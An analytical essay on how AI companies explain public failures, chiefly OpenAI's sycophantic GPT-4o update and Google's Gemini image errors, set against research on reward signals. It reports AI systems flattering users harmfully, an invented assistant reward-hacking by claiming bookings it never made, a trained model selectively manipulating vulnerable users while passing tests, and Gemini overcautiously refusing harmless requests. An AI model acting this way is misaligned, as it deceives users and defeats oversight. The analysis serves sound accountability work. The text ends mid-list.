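# What AI Companies Disclose After Public Failures, and Whether Competitors Can Learn From It

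## What a postmortem is and what a competitor needs from one

When an AI product fails in public, the company that built it often publishes what software engineers call a postmortem, a written account of what happened, why it happened and what will change. The large AI developers build similar products with similar methods, so one company's postmortem could in principle let the others avoid the same failure, if it describes the cause accurately and in enough detail.

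Companies differ a great deal in how much of that detail they give. After Google's chatbot Gemini drew inaccurate pictures of people in February 2024, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) blamed "our tuning" in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, but did not describe the tuning. After Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, the Grok team quoted the instructions it blamed, in a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". An engineer at a rival company could search her own product's instructions for similar wording, but Google's explanation gives her nothing specific to look for.

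### Where the postmortem comes from

The postmortem format comes from the engineers who keep large web services running. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook for those engineers, defines a postmortem as a record of an incident, its impact, the steps taken to stop it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a repeat. Google decides in advance which events require one, including user-visible downtime beyond a set threshold, any data loss, and a monitoring failure that left a person to find the problem.

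Medrano Llama (2022) showed Google's training example of a postmortem in a conference talk. It describes a 66-minute outage of an imaginary Shakespeare search engine, which lost an estimated 1.21 billion queries. The outage was caused by very heavy traffic after the discovery of a new sonnet, combined with a resource leak when searches failed. In a resource leak, software fails to release memory or other capacity it has finished using. Senior engineers review drafts of real postmortems before they circulate and ask, among other things, whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep".

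Good postmortems are also meant to be blameless, a practice Google traces to healthcare and avionics. John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for it in a 2012 essay that he reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy* (he gives the date in his introduction to Etsy's debriefing guide, 2016). He wanted engineers to be able to recount what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and what they had assumed. Engineers who fear punishment leave those details out, so managers know less about how the work is really done, and the hidden weakness goes unfixed and causes trouble for someone else. The ordinary account of a failure gives a person's mistake as the cause. Allspaw also asked for what he called the "second story", which treats the mistake as an effect and looks for the reasons the action made sense to that person at the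 time.

All this applies to documents that circulate among colleagues. A public account of an AI failure also reaches customers, journalists, regulators, lawyers and competitors, none of whom have promised not to assign blame. Companies still call these accounts postmortems and keep much of the layout. In May 2025, OpenAI explained why an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the explanation reminded him of "a good outage postmortem", but for a personality bug instead of an outage.

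### How a company trains and releases a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the explanation that Willison praised, also explains plainly how such a product is made. A developer first pre-trains a model on an enormous body of text, after which it can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one in two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the developer scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

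The scores come from reward signals, which may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts. In the simplest case the total is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. In an invented example, a blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a pleasant answer to the same question, with errors, scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, the pleasant answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training will push the model towards it. A competitor who reads only that a company "added a reward signal" therefore learns little, because the same signal can be harmless at one weight and harmful at another.

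The developer can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before what the user types. Changing the prompt requires no new training, so it is the quickest repair, but it can also easily break something. Products that carry out tasks also have scaffolding, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's inputs, passes its requests to tools such as a browser, and returns the results.

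Before releasing an update, OpenAI tests many small training adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model, so a fault can first appear when the adjustments are combined. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations can block a launch. Experts also talk to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and the developer looks at their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they use the model. If problems appear after these checks, the company can roll back the update by restoring an earlier version.

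A chatbot's failures can be harder to detect and explain than a search engine's. Everybody notices when pages stop loading, but a change in a chatbot's manner can pass every automated test. An engineer can usually find the faulty line in a program, but post-training changes a vast number of numerical parameters together, and nobody can tell just by inspecting them why the model now prefers one answer to another. The developer has to find the cause by experiment, if at all.

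### Depth and candor

An account can lack detail because the company is hiding something or because it does not know the cause, so it helps to distinguish depth from candor. Depth is how much causal detail an account gives, from naming a cause to describing it fully enough for others to reproduce it. Candor is whether the company states truthfully and completely what it knows, including what embarrasses it.

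In an invented example, a company updates an assistant that can book restaurant tables, and within days users complain of bookings that do not exist. During post-training, the company had added a reward signal from a second model, a grader, that assessed whether each conversation had ended with the task done. The grader received only the assistant's last message. Claiming to have made a booking scored as well as making one, so the assistant learned to claim bookings it had not made. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Two testers had reported false bookings nine days before the launch. The head of product released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had rated it highly, but most of them had given their ratings before going to the restaurant and finding out whether the booking existed.

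Suppose the company now publishes a long account. Its engineers describe the grader and explain why a false claim scored well. The automated tests, they say, checked only the wording of answers, not the booking records. They report that false claims fell from 6 percent of tasks to 0.4 percent once the grader had access to those records. They also write, "None of our automated tests showed a problem before launch." That statement is true, and readers will conclude from it that nobody at the company knew about the problem.

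Or suppose the company publishes a four-sentence statement. It says that the assistant claimed to have done things it had not done, and that two testers noticed this but the head of product released the update anyway because trial users liked it. The company adds that it does not yet know why the assistant behaves this way and that it has restored the previous version. An engineer at a competitor would learn nothing about graders from this statement, but it would not mislead anyone.

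The long account offers a technical lesson, meaning one about data, training, prompts or code. Another company can apply it only because the cause is specific. That company can search its own reward signals for a grader that is given only the final message. The short account offers a process lesson, meaning one about testing, review or release decisions, which a competitor can use without knowing the technical cause. That lesson might be to delay a launch when testers object to something users have had no chance to discover. Process lessons transfer more easily between companies, but many are so general ("we will test more") that competitors could not act on them and would not need to be told.

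### Five questions and four grades

Five questions cover what a competitor would want from an account:

1. What changed?
2. How did that cause the failure?
3. Why did the checks miss it?
4. Who decided to ship, and on what evidence?
5. What shows that the fix works?

Each answer gets one of four grades. It is *absent* if the company says nothing on the point or says it does not know. It is *named* if the company only names a component or category, such as "tuning". It is *specified* if an engineer elsewhere could look for the same thing in her own system. It is *reproducible* if an outsider with a comparable system could cause the same failure, repeat the same check or weigh the same evidence. The test is original to this reference, and no regulator or standards body uses it. Another author might well draw the lines elsewhere.

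Applied to the invented bookings, the test gives these results:

| Question | Long account | Short account |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Specified: a grader that read only the last message | Absent |
| How did that cause the failure? | Specified: a false claim scored as well as a real booking | Absent: the company does not know |
| Why did the checks miss it? | Specified: automated tests never looked at booking records | Named: trial users liked the update |
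| Who decided to ship, and on what evidence? | Absent | Specified: the head of product, on user ratings, against two testers' reports |
| What shows that the fix works? | Specified: false claims fell from 6 to 0.4 percent | Named: a return to the earlier version |

None of these answers is reproducible. For that, the company would have to publish the grader's instructions, the weight of its signal and a sample of the tasks, so that another laboratory could train a small model and reproduce the false bookings. Even then, the result might not carry over, because the same reward signal or system prompt line can affect different models differently.

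Adding the grades into one score would make little sense, because an excellent answer about the training change does not make up for silence about the release decision. Roughly, a competitor needs a grade of "specified" on the first two questions to learn a technical lesson, and on the third and fourth to learn a process lesson. The fifth question matters for both, because without evidence that the fix works, a competitor may copy one that does nothing.

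The grades measure only depth, so the long account does better on four of the five questions even though it is the misleading one. Judging candor requires evidence from outside the text, such as a leaked document, an independent investigation or a later admission by the company.

Asking for "the" cause can also mislead. Systems safety, the engineering tradition that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies to AI, holds that accidents arise from a combination of factors, not a simple chain of events. This makes it easy to misread an ablation, in which engineers remove one component at a time to see which one causes an effect. If two changes produce a fault only together, removing either one fixes it, so each looks like the only cause. Neither looks like a cause when each is enough to produce the fault alone, because the fault remains after one is removed. A company that describes how several factors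 interacted may therefore have answered the second question better than one that confidently names a single cause.

### What published frameworks ask for

Researchers and regulators have drawn up their own lists of what an incident report should hold. Some of these go well beyond the five questions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, deal with agents, AI systems that act through tools such as browsers and email accounts. They sort possible causes into three groups:

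- System factors are built in before use: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
- Contextual factors belong to the occasion: the task, the tools and the information the agent met, including malicious instructions planted in a web page.
- Cognitive errors are visible breakdowns in what the agent did with all this, in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The label does not imply a human-like mind.

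For each group, Ezell and colleagues list the information an investigator would need. An incident report should name the exact model, system version and tools involved, and give non-sensitive settings such as random seeds, so that somebody can rerun the event. Developers should also keep complete activity logs, as well as change logs recording the data, feedback and learning methods behind each new version, and provide both on request. The change logs would answer the first of the five questions and much of the second. The release decision gets less attention and is not among their system factors, though they say their list is not exhaustive.

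Ezell and colleagues used EchoLeak as a test case. In this 2025 vulnerability, an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it, and public advisories described what had happened. From public material, Ezell and colleagues could determine that the scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious input, but not why the agent complied or whether the patch was adequate. Of the five questions, the second therefore rates "named" and the fifth close to "absent".

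Official templates have companies report causes in stages. Under the European Commission's draft *Reporting Template* (2025) for high-risk systems, a company first gives preliminary conclusions and corrective actions, then gives its view of the root causes in the final report. The Commission followed in November 2025 with a template for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, with fields tied to the EU's Code of Practice for such models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The root cause analysis under the Code covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This is roughly what the second and third questions cover.

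*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the Commission's approach with two others. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, wants reports to categorise causes from the start, such as human error, misuse, or a failure in the data or the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asks for technical documentation and also recommends an independent agency to investigate what a company does not yet know when it reports. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on whether a report should explain an incident or merely flag it for investigation. Their own template has fields for organisational context and gaps in governance, and they would have companies log deployment approvals, which gives the fourth question a precedent. People filing reports mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Public postmortems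 could do the same, which would let a company be candid before its analysis is complete.

Many public failures would never enter these systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, reports that there was no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. The EU's legal term, "serious incident", covers death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A chatbot that flatters users or draws people inaccurately may well not meet that definition. The frameworks are also designed for investigators and regulators, who can ask for the logs, while a competitor has only the published text and no right to ask follow-up questions.

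## How OpenAI explained the flattering GPT-4o update

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released five major updates to it in about a year, each with new post-training to change its personality and make it more helpful. The April 2025 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained it twice, first in a short April post and then in the longer May post that Willison likened to an outage postmortem.

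### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Complaints came at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who asked mockingly about opening a café for soggy cereal and was told by ChatGPT that the idea had potential. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reprints an answer that called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius. In a more serious case, included in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

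OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The April post was online by April 30, when Willison linked to it, and the May post followed on May 2.

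### What each post explained

The April post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is only about a page long. OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted the model's default personality and given too much weight to short-term feedback, without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The model had drifted towards supportive but insincere answers. Much of the post is about remedies, such as giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, revising training methods and system prompts, and letting more users try updates early.

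An engineer at a competitor could infer from this that user feedback is risky, but not where in training OpenAI had used the feedback, what it had displaced, or whether anyone had tested for flattery. Willison called the post "relatively thin", but thought it notable that OpenAI had put anything about the episode on its news site.

In the May post, OpenAI described its training method and release checks before explaining the fault, so a reader can see where things went wrong. It also disclosed a weakness that went well beyond this update. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. These checks were unlikely to stop a model that harmed well-meaning people by agreeing with them.

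The two posts are not fully consistent about how OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In April, OpenAI described the votes as something it routinely used in shaping its models. In May, it wrote that this update had introduced an additional reward signal based on them. Willison was surprised that this use appeared to be new, since OpenAI had been collecting votes for a couple of years. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the votes in another way, for instance to pick example answers, but it did not explain. A company that already trains on votes would want to know whether the risk comes from the votes themselves or from this particular use of them.

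### How approval can outweigh honesty

OpenAI said it had combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. One of the changes was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

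An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user approval. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval carries a weight w and the primary reward carries the rest, 1 − w, the totals are:

- honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
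- flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w is one third. Below that, training favours honesty, and above it, flattery.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The same figures can show why separate tests might miss the problem. Suppose the company starts at a weight of 0.2 and has two changes ready, each of which raises the effective weight of approval by 0.1. When either change is tested alone, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. When the company ships both, the weight reaches 0.4 and the flattering answer wins. An engineer with only the separate tests would have seen the honest answer's lead shrink and might well have ignored it.

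OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to each reward signal. Competitors could have compared those weights with their own to judge how close their products were to the same fault. They would also have needed to know how much each signal's scores vary, because a signal that barely differs between answers has little influence at any weight. OpenAI did not explain what its "primary reward signal" measures. It is also not obvious how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward signal, since neither is a reward.

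OpenAI's explanation also omits how hard it trained the model to raise its score, which affects how much more often the model gives the answer that the weights favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's judgements of answers. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the bottom row of the table, the flattering answer leads by only 0.04. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, it would flatter the user 60 percent of the time after training with β at 10, and 88 percent of the time with β at 50.

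OpenAI hedged nearly every step of its account, calling it an "early assessment" and writing that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely" to have amplified the shift. The hedging was probably honest a week after the release, when the company wrote that it was still working to understand what had happened, but a competitor reading the post today still has only that early assessment.

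### Why the checks let the update through

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring users and users relying on models emotionally, but the release process did not use any of that work. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new model.

Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against good numbers and chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, a decision its May post called "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B results look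 good.

These checks had another problem, which OpenAI came close to describing but did not spell out. It trained the model on thumbs votes and also looked at thumbs votes among the results of its A/B tests. A model that has learned to get approval will do well on a test that measures approval, regardless of how it gets it. A competitor can use this lesson without knowing OpenAI's weights. If it includes a measure in the reward, it needs a different one to decide on release.

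Side-by-side comparisons may not do much to reveal sycophancy, because people can be poor at noticing it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one sycophantic and the other less so. The vast majority could not tell the two apart, and they rated both about equally high for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Some who did notice a difference attributed it to how they had phrased their prompts. OpenAI's trial users may have liked a flattering model without recognising the flattery.

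Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, give a fuller account of the decision. Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI may therefore have selected for approval twice, first by training on the votes and then by choosing the version that won the user tests. The May post says A/B tests measure usage patterns, but it does not mention that HH brought people back more often.

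The testers' warning also sounds stronger in this account. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, called Model Behavior, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place this before the launch. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both could be literally true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding. Even so, the May post gives the impression that the testers had only a vague unease, and that seems to be wrong. The post deserves credit for admitting a bad decision, but there is some doubt about how candidly it described the warning.

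### What OpenAI left out and what came later

The May post reports no tests with individual changes removed, so readers cannot tell whether the thumbs reward would have caused the sycophancy without the other changes, or whether the other changes would have caused it without the reward. OpenAI did not publish results from the offline evaluations or any figures from the A/B tests, including the number of users. It did not name who approved the launch, and it reported no measurement of sycophancy before or after the rollback. A Georgetown Law brief for policymakers and enforcers lists several of these gaps among its open questions.

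Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had originally launched with a system message (also called a system prompt) that had unintended effects on behaviour. The May post does not mention this possible cause, and refers to the system prompt only as part of the repair. Willison suspected a line that told the model to "match the user's vibe", but OpenAI had not confirmed that it had removed the line as part of the fix. Confirming this would have taken little effort and been useful to competitors.

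When OpenAI rolled back the update, it told users they were back on a version with more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify this version as GG, an update from late March, and count it as sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was already flattering people, and OpenAI added the thumbs reward only in the April update, then something else had already been pushing the model towards flattery. OpenAI does not address this in either post.

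OpenAI returned to the subject in August with its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next main model. The card described the rollback and the change of system prompt, and noted that prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does. It added nothing about what had gone wrong in April, but it did describe a new remedy. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations typical of real use, then used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the then-current GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard version 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

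The May post lacked figures like these. However, they describe a different model and compare it with a later version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI also does not say whether the same grader scored the answers in training and in testing. If it did, the offline figures partly measure how well the model had learned to score highly with that grader. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a new set of tests for emotional reliance, one of the subjects missing from the release checks in April.

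### What outside experiments can and cannot fill in

Long before the April update, researchers suspected that training on user approval encouraged flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes the usual method, in which people choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. As Shapira and colleagues summarise its findings, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. But a reward learned this way does not always favour flattery. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) tested an open reward model called Starling-RM by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The more answers there were to choose from, the less sycophantic the selected answer was.

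*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) came closest to predicting OpenAI's trouble. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The model gave safe answers at first but learned to encourage the users within a few rounds of training.

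Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the simulated users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. The experiment was deliberately exaggerated, and real users may not vote as the simulated ones did. Still, the results suggest that a company could add a general sycophancy test to its release checks, as OpenAI promised to do, and miss a model that flatters only a few people.

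For evidence from real users there is Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta that first appeared in the same month as OpenAI's May post. They had a signal much like OpenAI's, the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. About one answer in a thousand receives one. They trained a model to predict the hearts and used its prediction as a reward, next to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. And they published the weights:

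| Version | Helpfulness | Safety | Predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – | – |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test. The answers became more cheerful as the weight rose, and Han and colleagues also found reward hacking. People tend to leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the aggressive version began saying goodbye even when users weren't leaving. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 percent of its answers, compared with 0.7 percent at baseline. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so a reward based on it would do little to discourage pleasant falsehoods.

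This is a public version of the experiment OpenAI left out, with one weight changed and everything else held the same. The weights can't be applied directly to ChatGPT. Han and colleagues used separate sets of prompts for the three rewards, so their figures do not work quite like the weighted sum in the invented example. They also measured tone and hearts, but not whether the model agreed with users who were wrong.

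Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement with mistaken users. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models then scored the responses. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When Shapira and colleagues had a model produce several answers and kept the best-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. An average across all questions may therefore look good even when the reward makes a model more sycophantic on some of them.

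Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that if people favour answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. ChatGPT users do this when they give an answer a thumbs up or down. The researchers have not tested the idea, and they note that public accounts like OpenAI's leave open when the bias enters the reward and when training amplifies it.

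The most recent evidence makes the simple explanation based on user approval look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Meta, examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this gap came from cases in which the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

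The collection most like ChatGPT's votes is Chatbot Arena, a site where ordinary users compare answers from different models. When a user there made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the gap was slightly negative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of these choices, so they cannot show how the gaps would affect one. But the contrast suggests that who votes and what they think they are voting on matter a great deal, and OpenAI's account describes neither.

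In a separate experiment, they trained a small model on scores from an automated judge, using 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time when the judge's instructions emphasised a value, compared with 36.9 percent when they played it down. The difference was a third of a percentage point after 10 training steps and almost three points after 1,000. A short trial can therefore miss the effect of a small change in the reward, which can grow with further training.

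Bhattacharjee and colleagues also offer evidence on memory, which OpenAI had tentatively suspected of contributing to the problem. They tested 14 models from several companies, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version of the model OpenAI had updated. The effect shrank when a long stretch of other text separated the profile from the question. The profiles were synthetic and fuller than what a chatbot might remember about a real person, so the figures can't be used to estimate what happened in April 2025. But they suggest that memory is more likely to have contributed than OpenAI's wording implied.

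A competitor could use these papers to design a sensible experiment on its own product. But it could not determine which of OpenAI's changes made GPT-4o more flattering, because nobody outside OpenAI has the rewards, the data or the withdrawn model.

### How the two posts score

| Question | April post | May post |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Named: personality adjustments and user feedback | Specified: a new reward based on thumbs votes. Memory and fresher data are only named |
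| How did that cause the failure? | Named: too much weight on short-term feedback | Specified, with hedges: the combined changes weakened the primary reward |
| Why did the checks miss it? | Absent | Specified: no sycophancy test, and A/B tests that could not show the problem |
| Who decided to ship, and on what evidence? | Absent | Evidence specified: good user tests against testers' doubts. The person is absent |
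| What shows that the fix works? | Named: a return to an earlier version | Named: the same, with no measurement |

The May post's grade on the second question is the most debatable. "Specified" seems fair because an engineer at another company can check whether her company has recently added an approval signal and whether that has weakened older signals. A stricter grader might object that OpenAI only believed this was the cause, and that the March version's sycophancy suggests there were others.

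To earn a grade of "reproducible", OpenAI would have had to publish at least the relative weights, a description of the primary reward, and the results of training with and without the thumbs votes. Han and colleagues published much of the equivalent information for a chatbot with real users, including the side effects, though they were not responding to a scandal and withheld some figures.

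## How Google explained Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, a year before the flattering GPT-4o update, Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to draw people. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures with obvious historical errors. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a request for a portrait of a Founding Father of America that produced a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. Other users got a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era.

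Gemini also often refused to draw white people, though not always. It drew them for a Post reporter who asked for an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man shortly before Google paused all pictures of people on February 22. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions, and it is still unclear how common the fault was. Raghavan published his explanation on February 23.

### The two causes Google gave

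Raghavan explained that Gemini's image feature ran on a separate Google image model called Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as sexually explicit pictures, and to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became, "over time", far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

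Raghavan's phrase "over time" is unclear. A finished model becomes more cautious only if somebody retrains it or changes its instructions or the filters around it. He may have meant the months of development or the three weeks after launch, and a competitor would draw different lessons from each. If the caution built up during development, Google's release tests missed it, whereas if it came after launch, Google changed a live product without noticing the effect.

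Caution also explains only some of the refusals. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes Gemini lecturing users who asked for pictures of white people but readily drawing people of other races. A model that had simply become overcautious about race would have refused both kinds of request. Raghavan did not explain why Gemini treated them differently.

He also reminded readers that hallucinations are a known problem with all language models. But hallucinations had little to do with these pictures, which by his own account came from something Google had done on purpose.

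### What "tuning" could mean

Engineers often use "tuning" to mean fine-tuning, but they also use it for any adjustment. Raghavan's sentence could describe at least three different designs, and each would need a different fix.

Google may have trained the image model further on pictures in which, say, doctors varied in sex and skin colour, until the word "doctor" produced a similar mix. If the model wasn't also trained on pictures of popes or medieval kings, it would not have learned to treat those as exceptions, and the variety could have spread to them. To fix this, engineers would have to add historical examples, train the model again and check that its pictures of doctors still varied.

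Or Google may have left the image model alone and changed the requests it received. In this design, a program between the chatbot and the image model adds words to what the user typed. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post the example of "portrait of a chef" becoming "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". The image model then correctly draws what the edited request describes. The fault is that the program has no rule for when to leave a request unchanged. Google could fix this without retraining the image model by adding a rule that covers historical settings and requests that already specify a race.

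The third possibility is that Google used the system prompt to instruct Gemini to vary the people when it turned a user's request into a description for Imagen 2. Engineers could then try a fix within minutes by adding a sentence about historical subjects to the prompt. They would still have to test it on many requests, because a chat model may not follow such an instruction consistently.

Mitchell also suggested that Google might generate ten pictures, sort them by skin tone and show the top four. Google's later figures make this unlikely to be the main cause. *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on the next image model, includes a test in which Imagen 2 drew people in various professions. Only 5 percent had skin tones of 7 or 8 on the ten-point Monk scale, and none had the darkest two. At that rate, only about 40 percent of ten-picture batches would include even one such person, and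 in the rest, sorting would have no such picture to move to the top. Sorting by skin tone also would not explain why a Founding Father was drawn in a headdress.

### What outsiders found

Most journalists who looked into the fault concluded that something was rewording users' requests. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reported this as fact. It also advertised a podcast interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss "why Gemini rewrites your prompts", a phrase that came from the hosts and not from him.

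The most useful experiment came from a Tom's Guide reporter, who entered similar requests for people in medieval England into ImageFX, another Google tool that ran on Imagen 2. ImageFX drew historically plausible people, he wrote in *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024). That suggests the fault lay outside the image model, which fits the pale skin tones in Google's own test. But he tried only a few requests, and Gemini could have been using a specially trained copy of Imagen 2.

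It is much harder to tell whether a separate program rewrote the requests or the chat model was instructed to rewrite them. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reports that a user on X claimed to have got Gemini to describe how it inserted terms such as "South Asian" and "non-binary". This is weak evidence because chatbots can invent instructions when users ask for them, although Ars Technica found the description consistent with how system prompts work.

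Mike Solana, the founder of the news site Pirate Wires, published by far the most specific account. According to people close to the project whom Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, did not name, the steps were as follows:

1. Gemini recognised a request for a picture and passed it to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite such requests.
2. The smaller model turned "show me an auto mechanic" into several descriptions, each with a different ethnicity or sex.
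3. The image model checked the descriptions against safety rules, drew the pictures and checked those too.

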